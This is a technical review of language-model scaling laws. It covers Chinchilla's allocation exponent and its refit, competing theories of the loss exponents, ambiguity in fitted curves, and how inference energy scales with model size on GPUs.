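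Porian and colleagues tuned their models for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased their exponent toward Chinchilla's, although their checks suggest the effect was small. Other studies have reported different exponents. DeepSeek found 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues, who got 0.52 on the same collection, suspected that DeepSeek had repeated some of it during training. They also cite an exponent of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network. An exponent near 1/2 is therefore well supported for transformers, but researchers can't assume it for every design.

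### Refitting Chinchilla's third estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave an exponent of 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this result using data recovered from a published graph. They read the size and compute of 245 runs from the points' positions and the loss from the points' colors. They then excluded five outliers with very little data per parameter and refitted the formula.

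| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The refitted exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is consistent with the estimates from Hoffmann and colleagues' first two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a confidence interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

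Hoffmann and colleagues first attributed the low value from the third method to real curvature in the data. They later confirmed that a scaling mistake had made their fitting program stop before it reached the best fit. The same mistake kept the estimates from changing much when the program refitted resampled data, which made the uncertainty look much smaller than it was. The published paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

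At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants give a best model size of about 41 billion parameters, and the refitted ones give 73 billion, close to the 70 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The gap widens at larger budgets. For a budget 1,000 times larger, the original constants give about 1 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, and the refitted ones give about 2.5 trillion parameters and 39 trillion tokens. A developer using the original constants would therefore collect more than twice as much text as one using the refitted constants.

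### Whether the exponent drifts

The formula β/(α + β) gives a constant only because the loss has one term for parameters and one for data. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) works out what happens when the loss has several terms with different exponents.

Training data usually mixes sources such as web text, code and mathematics, so the data part of the loss may contain terms that fall at different rates. Suppose one term falls with an exponent of 0.5 and another with 0.25, while α, the exponent for model size, is 0.35. At small budgets the first term can dominate, and the optimal model size then grows as training compute to the power 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. The first term shrinks faster, so the second eventually dominates and this exponent falls to 0.25/0.60, or 0.42. Equivalently, the exponent of training compute against model size rises from 1.7 to 2.4.

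Competing terms on the parameter side have the opposite effect. As the faster one fades, the loss becomes less responsive to model size, and the allocation exponent rises. Zhao and Ren prove that, when parameters and data contribute separately to the loss,

rate of drift = a · Var(α)/mean(α) − (1 − a) · Var(β)/mean(β)

The rate is how fast the logarithm of a/(1 − a) changes with the logarithm of compute. The means and variances weight each term by its current contribution to the slope of the loss. Drift is unavoidable if only one side has competing terms, but if both do, the two sides' effects can partly or wholly cancel.

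Poor tuning can make an exponent appear to drift with scale. When researchers choose a learning rate for one model size and use it for all the others, runs far from that size do worse than they should, which shifts the fitted exponent. In the Chinchilla runs, Zhao and Ren's two correction methods lowered an exponent fitted to small pilot runs from 0.67 to 0.56 and 0.53. At large compute budgets, the corrections reduced the excess loss from choosing the wrong model size by 57 and 76 percent. The corrections are therefore useful for prediction, but these results don't show how much of the change in the exponent was true drift.

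Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the allocation exponent is fixed. In their theory, parameters and data have the same loss exponent, which makes the allocation exponent exactly 1/2, and changes in design or data alter only the coefficients. The best number of tokens per parameter could therefore differ between kinds of models while the allocation exponent stayed the same. They found that an exponent of 1/2 agreed well with the data for Chinchilla's models and for a separate family called Farseer.

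In the measurements so far, any drift in the exponent is modest. Porian and colleagues' tuned models and Hoffmann and colleagues' larger ones together cover more than five orders of magnitude in compute, and both sets give exponents close to 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues did see a slight downward bend at their highest compute budgets, which would make the best large models somewhat smaller than a straight line predicts.

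A small drift in the exponent would be hard to detect because the loss changes little near the best model size. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model four times too large, trained on a quarter of the proper data, has a reducible loss only about 13 percent higher than the best model's, but making up the difference would take about twice the compute.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a more sensitive test in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They plotted the reducible loss throughout each training run and rescaled the curves so that they all ended at the same point. When data grew with model size at the right rate, the curves for models of different sizes coincided almost perfectly. For transformers trained on records of chess games, data had to grow as N^1.02, an allocation exponent of 0.50. Changing the power to 1.2,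 an allocation exponent of 0.45, barely affected the final losses but visibly separated the curves. The test could help researchers look for drift in larger models, although a badly chosen learning rate also separates the curves. The transformers in these experiments had only about 10 to 80 million parameters.

### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal size gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay each time someone uses the model, and smaller models cost less to run. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that developers therefore began to train small models on more tokens than Chinchilla's rule prescribes, accepting higher training costs to make the models cheaper to use.

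GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 1,100 tokens per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter model, 4,500 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

Training 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. As a rough estimate from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with a tenth of that compute, using about 38 billion parameters and 0.7 trillion tokens. But the larger model would need nearly five times as much compute for every token it later processed. The smaller model would use less compute in total once it had processed more than about 26 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a widely used model. The estimate assumes that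 Chinchilla's formula still holds for 70 times as much data as any run used to fit it, and that Alibaba's text and methods would give the same constants.

The models that developers build follow a different line from the compute-optimal one. When every model in a family is trained on the same amount of text, training compute scales with model size with an exponent of 1 instead of 2. This was roughly true of GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG at 300 billion tokens, and it is true of Qwen3 at 36 trillion. Between the two groups, compute per parameter rose about 120-fold. As with groups of organisms, no one could have predicted that jump from the slope within either group.

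## Pretraining loss: are its exponents fixed?

The allocation exponent, β/(α + β), depends only on the ratio between the two loss exponents. If α and β were half as large, the best split of compute between parameters and data would stay the same, but extra compute would reduce the loss much less. Under the best split, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). Besiroglu and colleagues' values of 0.348 and 0.366 give an exponent of 0.18, so a thousandfold increase in compute removes 71 percent of the reducible loss. If α and β were half as large, the same increase would remove 46 percent.

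Whether these exponents will hold for much larger models depends on what produces them. Researchers have looked for the cause in the design of transformers and in the statistics of text. Some doubt that a single exponent describes the curve.

### Fixed exponents from a shared design

Liu and Gore base their fixed allocation exponent on a stronger claim, that all current language models have the same loss exponents. Their formula is

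L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, m is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), ℓ is its depth (how many layers it has) and L₀ is the irreducible loss. Training time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so larger parameter updates count for more. A different mechanism produces each term.

The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Often one next token is far more likely than the others, and its score must be far above the rest for its probability to be near 1. As the probability approaches 1, the training signal weakens. Liu and Gore calculate that this part of the loss falls as τ^(−1/3) whatever the details of the text, so halving it takes eight times the training time.

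The width term arises because a language model represents many more features of text than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

The depth term comes from averaging across layers. In trained models, successive layers seem to make similar small corrections instead of building a deep hierarchy. If their errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers makes the squared error fall as 1/ℓ. If the layers were instead steps in one smooth process, the loss would fall much faster, as 1/ℓ³, but Liu and Gore find that the evidence favors averaging.

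The exponents for parameters, data and compute follow from these terms:

1. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With N fixed, a network that is 1 percent wider must be about 2 percent shallower.
2. The extra width lowers the width term by 1 percent of its value, and the lost depth raises the depth term by 2 percent of its value. At the best shape these changes cancel, so the width term is twice the depth term and m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).
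3. Width and depth therefore grow in a constant ratio. N grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).
4. If every training step uses new text, the number of tokens D is roughly proportional to training time, so the time term falls as D^(−1/3).
5. With 1/3 for both parameters and data, αβ/(α + β) gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute.

Like the supply-network theory of metabolism, this argument gets its exponents from a design that all members of the group share.

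### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three model families with the exponents held at their predicted values, then let the exponents vary as a check.

| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
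| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponents for time and data are close to 1/3. The evidence on model size is weaker. Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction, and Farseer's parameter exponent is about three below. If the true parameter exponent were 0.30 instead of 1/3, the parameter term would be 26 percent larger than predicted after a thousandfold increase in model size.

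The formula applies only to large, well-trained models, so Liu and Gore left out the 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss. They chose the cutoffs that gave the smallest standard errors with the exponents fixed at their predicted values. Standard errors shrink when the points lie close to the assumed curve, so this procedure tends to remove runs that fit the theory poorly.

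Liu and Gore acknowledge that the Pythia results are less conclusive for width and depth than for time. The width and depth results rest on six models and a formula with three adjustable numbers. Farseer cannot separate width from depth because its designers increased both in proportion. The compute exponent of 1/6 fits the Chinchilla data with an R² of 0.9995, but the fit uses only seven points, and Liu and Gore located each one with a curve that already assumed exponents of 1/3. They also cite two published values of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to 1/3. However, 0.28 came from the fitting mistake that Besiroglu and colleagues uncovered, so only 0.37 counts as support.

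Even if the exponents are fixed, developers have to measure the coefficients. The best number of tokens per parameter depends on the cube of a ratio between two coefficients, which magnifies small differences in that ratio. Liu and Gore estimate 21 tokens per parameter for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and 60 ± 38 for Pythia.

### Exponents inherited from the data

The more common view is that the loss follows a power law because the data do. Brill (2024) describes two older theories of this kind in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*.

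Yasaman Bahri and colleagues treat a network as approximating a smooth function on a surface of d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways the data vary. Suppose the network divides this surface into N pieces and fits a flat patch to each. The sides of the pieces shrink as N^(−1/d). The error of a flat patch grows as the square of the side, and the squared error grows as the fourth power of the side, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 1/3 would require 12 dimensions, and 0.1 would require 40. For simpler models, researchers have derived a similar result from the data's spectrum, which is how much the data vary in each direction. If that variation falls as a power law from the strongest direction to the weakest, the loss also falls as a power law.

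Eric Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that learning the kth most useful one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once a model has learned the top n skills, learning all the others would lower the loss by a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters, α is the loss exponent. In both theories, a different kind of data should produce a different exponent.

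Brill derives both from a single model of data based on percolation theory, which describes how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters. Each cluster represents a set of inputs that require the same behavior. At a critical density of filled sites, cluster sizes follow a power law and the clusters serve as skills. Well above that density, one huge cluster dominates, and the flat-patch theory applies. At the critical density, the model predicts a data exponent of 1/2 for data with many dimensions, if the network models each cluster well. Brill tested the theory only on artificial data and left open how the theory's measure of model size relates to parameters.

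### Predicting an exponent from text

None of these theories had predicted an exponent for a particular body of text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) did, using two measurable properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as more of the preceding text is known.

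1. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from the noise, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. With n preceding tokens in view, the uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the longest useful context in place of n gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

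The argument assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. They measured β and γ in TinyStories, a set of AI-written short stories, and in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
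| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained small transformers on growing amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions over most of the range for TinyStories and the whole range for WikiText. Because the theory has no adjustable parameters, this is a harder test than fitting a curve to the results.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether the exponent changes with the text. The two predictions differ by 0.044, only about 1.6 times the combined uncertainty, although both are far below 1/3. Another problem is that the theory describes the loss above its limit, but Cagnetta and colleagues compared curves of the total loss, which treats the limit as negligible. If the limit isn't negligible, the exponents they measured are too low.

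Their models could also use only a few tens of tokens of context, while modern models can read more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The theory therefore implies that the exponent could change once there is enough data for models to use longer contexts.

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories are right, but at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the statistics of the text set the exponent. Later, its predictions become sharply peaked, and the softmax mechanism sets the exponent. In that case, small experiments would underestimate the value of more data. Ten times as much data removes 35 percent of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.185, and 54 percent if it is 1/3.

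### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the training data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links between random pairs and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a random neighbor. Neither the links nor the sequences follow a power law. Transformers trained to predict the next point still had a loss that fell as a power law. A power law fitted the results about 7 times better than an exponential curve when model size varied and 24 times better when the amount of data varied.

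This supports Liu and Gore's claim that loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. But the exponents changed as Barkeshli and colleagues moved the data step by step from random walks to real text.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
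| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The parameter exponent halved, which is hard to reconcile with a single value for all data. The data exponent was much steadier once the data resembled language, but it settled near 1/2 instead of 1/3.

The parameter exponent also seemed to depend on the training method. On web text, the exponent was 0.35 with the usual way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with a method that adjusts them to the network's width. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

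The exponent of 0.35 conflicts with the inverse-width rule. These networks had two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048, and their vocabulary tables held at least half of the parameters, so parameter count grew more slowly than the square of the width. If loss had fallen in inverse proportion to width, its parameter exponent would have been between about 0.67 and 1. Liu and Gore could reply that their theory doesn't cover such small networks.

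*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a larger effect from the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the parameters. With plain gradient descent, the R² of a power-law fit dropped from 0.985 to 0.251 as the data's spectrum changed, because the curve bent and its exponent approached zero. With either of two more elaborate optimizers, R² stayed above 0.98 throughout.

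### Tests that could separate the theories

It would be useful to train the same model, with the same method, on several texts whose values of γ/(2β) differ by much more than those of TinyStories and WikiText. Training would have to continue until the predictions were sharply peaked, with enough long runs to estimate each text's loss floor. If the loss exponents still differed in the same order as γ/(2β), they would come from the data. If they all approached 1/3, Liu and Gore would be right about the late stage of training.

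The theories also disagree about repeated text. Liu and Gore think that the number of steps limits training and that, once a text is large and varied enough, further passes over it could keep lowering the loss. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, repetition does not reduce the noise in the measured correlations, so the amount of distinct text limits how much context a model can use. Researchers could test this by continuing to train on a fixed text and checking whether the loss keeps following the τ^(−1/3) curve or levels off.

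### More than one exponent

Both theories may be looking for a constant that the full curve doesn't have. The machine-learning researcher Ethan Caballero and colleagues earlier proposed the broken neural scaling law, which joins several straight segments on a log-log plot with smooth bends. With one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

Here a is the floor. The part above the floor falls with exponent c₀ well before the bend and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well after it. The constant d sets where the bend occurs, and f sets how gradual it is.

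*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several quantities that change at once, such as parameters, data, training steps and learning rate. Its formula can also describe a loss that rises, for example when a model overfits a small data set. When fitted to smaller runs, the formula gave the best predictions for larger ones in 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, and the standard formula never came first. On Chinchilla's loss data, its typical error was 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the standard formula. For a loss of 2.2 with a floor of 1.8, an error of 1.7 percent is almost a tenth of the reducible part.

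A flexible formula can fit the available data well and still miss a change of exponent at larger sizes. Caballero and colleagues studied a puzzle on which networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Even in a simulation without noise, their formula predicted the curve beyond a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

### The floor changes the exponent

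In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers and found that the fitted exponent depended on the loss floor. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, using up to about 200 petaflop-hours of compute (a petaflop-hour is 3.6 × 10^18 operations). For AdamW, a standard optimizer, fitting a single power law gave an exponent of 0.074 with a floor of 1.05. When they held the floor to a small value, the exponent fell to 0.048.

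They preferred a curve with two power-law terms, which raised R² from 0.997 to 0.9999. For AdamW, its exponents were 0.19 and 0.027, although elsewhere in the paper they give values from 0.11 to 0.21 for the steeper one. The table compares their two curves with a third, which has Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6 and meets the two-term curve at 1 and 200 petaflop-hours.

| Curve | Floor | Exponent | Loss at 200 petaflop-hours | Loss at 200,000 petaflop-hours |
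|---|---|---|---|---|
| One power law | 1.05 | 0.074 | 2.50 | 1.92 |
| Two power laws | 0.11 | 0.19 and 0.027 | 2.53 | 2.01 |
| Exponent set to 1/6 | 2.06 | 0.167 | 2.53 | 2.20 |

Between 1 and 200 petaflop-hours, the single power law and the curve with an exponent of 1/6 both stay within 0.03 of the two-term curve. At 200,000 petaflop-hours, roughly the compute used for Chinchilla, the three curves are far apart. The curve with an exponent of 1/6 needs all of that compute to reach a loss of 2.20, while the two-term curve needs a twentieth of it. The 1/6 curve predicts the highest loss of the three because it has the highest floor, even though its exponent is more than twice that of the single power law.

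The two-term curve fits best, but its floor of 0.11 is hard to believe because it would make web text almost perfectly predictable. Liu and Gore's fits put the floor at about 1.8 for Chinchilla's text and 1.5 for Farseer's. A term with an exponent of 0.027 shrinks by only 22 percent over four orders of magnitude, so it may include part of the floor.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this kind of ambiguity in the standard formula, using four published sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's. For each set, they found the usual best fit, then searched for other values of the five constants that fitted the runs at least as well. They extended the fitted curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed for a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another.

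Part of that spread arose because the usual fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit. But better fitting doesn't always remove the problem. In artificial data, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits instead of a single curve.

A practical attraction of Liu and Gore's proposal is that fixing the exponents in advance would remove much of this ambiguity, since only the floor and the coefficients would remain to be fitted. But if their exponents were slightly wrong, the narrower range would give false confidence.

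### The cost of halving the loss

At an exponent of 1/6, halving the reducible loss takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute, and halving it twice takes 4,096 times. At 0.05, which Kaplan and colleagues fitted without a loss floor, halving the total loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. These figures aren't competing forecasts, because the first exponent applies to reducible loss and the second to total loss.

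Suppose the loss is 2.2 and the floor is 1.8. Halving the reducible part, which lowers the loss to 2.0, takes 64 times the compute if the exponent is 1/6. Kaplan's law, with an exponent of 0.05, predicts the same drop for only about 7 times the compute (1.1^20). Its forecast is more optimistic despite the smaller exponent because the law has no floor. On the curve with the floor, the local exponent of the total loss is 0.05 when the loss is 2.57, but only 0.03 when it is 2.2.

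Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that building ever larger language models is an unsustainable use of energy because the scaling exponents are small. They put the exponents between 0.05 and 0.10 and point out that, at 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources.

They also answer the objection that such exponents are low only because the fits left out the floor. Suppose the floor is a fraction p of the loss at size 1, and the rest of the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3. The floor then dominates once the size N is well above ((1 − p)/p)³, which is about a million when p is 1 percent. Modern models are far larger than that, so their total loss falls with an exponent much smaller than 1/3.

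The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that further progress takes a lot of compute. Near the floor, the total loss changes slowly because little reducible loss remains, and it would do so even if removing the rest took little compute. The figure of 1,024 doesn't apply near the floor either, because no amount of compute can halve a loss of 2.2 when the floor is 1.8.

Succi and colleagues' other argument uses the 4/d rule, which they describe as a lower bound on the exponent. They put the number of dimensions in language data at around 100, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and add that rough, irregular data, like the velocities in a turbulent fluid, would lower it further. They conclude that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, but a lower bound cannot show that an exponent is small. Brill notes that the loss can fall faster than the rule predicts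 when the function is unusually simple. The rule also concerns an error that shrinks to zero, so it should be compared with exponents for the reducible loss. In the fits to Chinchilla and Farseer, these are between 0.30 and 0.37 for parameters and data.

Returns still diminish. If the energy per operation stays constant, an exponent of 1/6 means that each halving of the reducible loss takes 64 times the training energy. Succi and colleagues did not measure energy use, and they apply the same range of exponents to data, parameters and compute, although training energy depends on compute. They also leave out improvements in method. Ferbach and colleagues developed a new optimizer, and AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same losses. If such gains multiplied, about twelve of them would offset that 64-fold increase.

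## Inference energy and model size

Developers train a model once, but inference, or running the model, uses energy for every token. A gram of elephant uses much less energy than a gram of mouse, which raises the question of whether a parameter in a large model uses less energy to run than one in a small model.

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token, and the chip also has to read every parameter from memory. Both the operations and the memory reads are proportional to N, so this simple count suggests that energy per token should grow with model size with an exponent of 1. Any lower exponent has to come from energy uses that grow more slowly than the model.

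### A nearly linear fit

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured the energy use of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model read a prompt of 64 tokens and wrote 256 tokens on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) common in data centers. They subtracted the power that the chip draws when idle. With P as the number of parameters in billions and E as the energy in joules (J), two formulas described the results well:

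E = 76.6 · P^0.91

E = 28.2 + 57.7 · P

Alibaba released five sizes of Qwen2.5 in this range, so the fit uses at most five points. The models span 1.4 orders of magnitude in size, compared with 3.7 for Kleiber's 13 animals.

The power law and the straight line agree to within about 4 percent for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion, the power law gives 41 J and the straight line gives 57 J. The reported R² of 0.998 does little to show which is right, because this 16 J gap is tiny compared with the roughly 800 J difference between the smallest and largest models.

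The second formula adds a fixed amount of energy to an amount proportional to model size, so it can resemble a sublinear law even though it has no sublinear term. Its local exponent is the proportional part divided by the total, or 57.7P/(28.2 + 57.7P).

| Parameters | Energy | Energy per billion parameters | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57 J | 114 J | 0.51 |
| 1 billion | 86 J | 86 J | 0.67 |
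| 7 billion | 432 J | 62 J | 0.93 |
| 14 billion | 836 J | 60 J | 0.97 |
| 70 billion | 4,067 J | 58 J | 0.99 |

The last row only illustrates the arithmetic. It is outside the range Wang and colleagues tested, and a model that large, stored at the usual 16 bits per parameter, wouldn't fit on a single A100.

According to this formula, larger models use less energy per parameter, but never less than 57.7 J per billion parameters. Under Kleiber's law, energy per gram keeps falling as animals get heavier. When extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the power law predicts 29 percent less energy than the straight line.

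The fixed energy use probably recurs with every token. When Wang and colleagues varied the length of the answer, energy rose by 1.72 J per token, with almost no separate energy use per request. Spread over 256 tokens, the fixed 28.2 J is about 0.11 J per token. Software is a likely cause, because the computer's main processor has to start a long series of small programs on the GPU for each token, and starting each one takes about as long for a small model as for a large one.

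### Lower exponents in other tests

Two studies from August 2026 give much lower exponents. Chkir, Danish and colleagues tested four models on an A100 (*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*). Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models and others on two newer chips, the H100 and H200 (*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*). The table's exponents for both studies come from only the smallest and largest models in each row.

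| Test | Parameters | Energy per output token | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, A100 | 0.5 to 14 billion | about 0.2 to 3.3 J | 0.91 |
| Chkir, A100, one request | 1.3 to 7 billion | 1.60 to 4.89 J | 0.67 |
| Vellaisamy, H200, one request | 1 to 8 billion | 2.18 to 4.87 J | 0.39 |
| Vellaisamy, H200, 16 requests, longer prompts | 1 to 8 billion | 0.39 to 1.40 J | 0.62 |

In the third row, a model eight times larger uses only 2.2 times the energy, mainly because the GPU is idle more of the time with the small model. In a test with four requests at a time, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the GPU was active 29 percent of the time with the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 57 percent with the 8-billion one. An idle GPU still draws power. In one of the lightest workloads on an H100, 61 percent of the small model's energy went to keeping the GPU on with the model loaded, and only 14 percent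 went to computation.

Both 2026 studies counted the chip's idle power, which Wang and colleagues did not. They also used general-purpose software, while Wang and colleagues used a program designed to serve models efficiently. Both differences add more to the energy use of small models, relative to their size, and so lower the exponent. The coefficient changes too. On an A100, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 1.7 J per token in tests by Wang and colleagues and 4.9 J in tests by Chkir and colleagues.

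These exponents are rough. The four models that Chkir and colleagues tested differ in design as well as size, and a second set of runs with the same prompt length gave 3.9 J for the largest model instead of 4.9 J, which alone lowers the exponent from 0.67 to 0.54. Because the exponent varies this much with the software and the method of measurement, it is a poor basis for predicting the energy use of a much larger model.

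### What the chip spends energy on

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process all its tokens together. The chip therefore uses each parameter it fetches from memory many times, and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the parameters again for every token, so memory traffic limits the speed. In one type of layer, Wang and colleagues counted about 95 operations per byte read from memory during prefill and about 8 during decoding.

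*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives energy figures for the H100 that show decoding uses far more energy for memory than for arithmetic. An operation takes 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and moving one bit from memory takes 11.68. For a single request, the two operations per parameter take about 1 picojoule, while fetching the parameter's 16 bits takes 187. A model with 7 billion parameters would use 0.007 J for arithmetic and 1.3 J for memory. These are estimates from component figures, and they leave out overheads such as waiting.

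Prefill usually uses little energy by comparison. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, the energy for a 256-token answer stayed within 2 percent of 440 J. Prefill accounts for more of the energy when prompts are long and answers are short. With 16 requests and prompts of 4,096 tokens, the small Llama used 7.46 J per output token for 10-token answers and 0.72 J for 512-token answers. Total energy was still five times as high for the longer answers, rising from 1,190 to 5,930 J, because the model wrote 51 times as many tokens.

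**Batching.** A chip can serve several requests at once, reading the parameters once for the whole batch. By the H100 figures above, a batch of about 180 would make arithmetic as demanding as reading the parameters. Power rises much less than output as the batch grows. An H100 draws about 300 watts with one request and 600 with 128, according to measurements cited by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The 1/W Law*. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests with 512-token prompts, going from one request to 16 cut the small Llama's energy per token 11-fold.

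Each conversation in a batch has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. The chip normally reads this cache back for every new token, so as the text gets longer, reading it takes more energy and batching helps less. The 11-fold energy saving fell to 6-fold with 2,048-token prompts and to less than 4-fold with 4,096-token prompts. Longer answers also raise the energy per token, from 0.34 J when a 3-billion-parameter Llama wrote 128 tokens to 1.60 J when it wrote 8,192.

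The cache also takes up memory, which limits how many conversations fit on a chip. Chen and colleagues calculated from published power measurements that H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama can hold 512 conversations of about 2,000 tokens but only 8 of about 128,000. They found that energy per token is about 40 times higher for the longer conversations.

The size of the cache depends as much on design as on parameter count. Based on the layer counts that Wang and colleagues list, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 stores about 57 kilobytes per token of context, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores 131, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 stores 262. The larger Qwen model has about 4.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one and stores 4.6 times as much per token. It has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 but stores only twice as much, which is an exponent of 1/2.

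When a service handles many requests at once, it can read more data per token from the cache than from the parameters. Llama 3's 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. If 64 requests share each read of the parameters, that comes to 0.25 gigabytes per token. If each conversation is 8,000 tokens long, the cache adds about 1 gigabyte per token, four times as much. How energy grows with model size then depends mostly on how the cache grows. Some designs limit its growth by letting parts of the model share cache entries or by looking back only a fixed number of tokens. In Chkir and colleagues' tests, such designs used 3 to 4 percent more energy per token when the context grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens, while older designs used 17 to 18 percent more.

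**Communication between chips.** An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 400 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs at least ten of them. The chips then have to exchange results to produce each token. Wang and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on one A100 and then split each layer across four. For short prompts, output fell from 22 to 19 tokens a second, and communication took up more than 60 percent of the computing time during decoding. They did not measure energy in this test, but four chips producing fewer tokens a second than one chip almost certainly use more energy per token. With long prompts and short answers, splitting the layers across two chips raised output by 37 percent. For models too large for one chip, the extra energy used because of communication could push the exponent above 1. Measurements on models that fit on one chip cannot capture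 this effect or any jump in energy use between one chip and several.

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, combine most of these causes in one formula for decoding:

energy per token = c + α · (parameter data/batch size) + β · (cache data) + p · (time per token)

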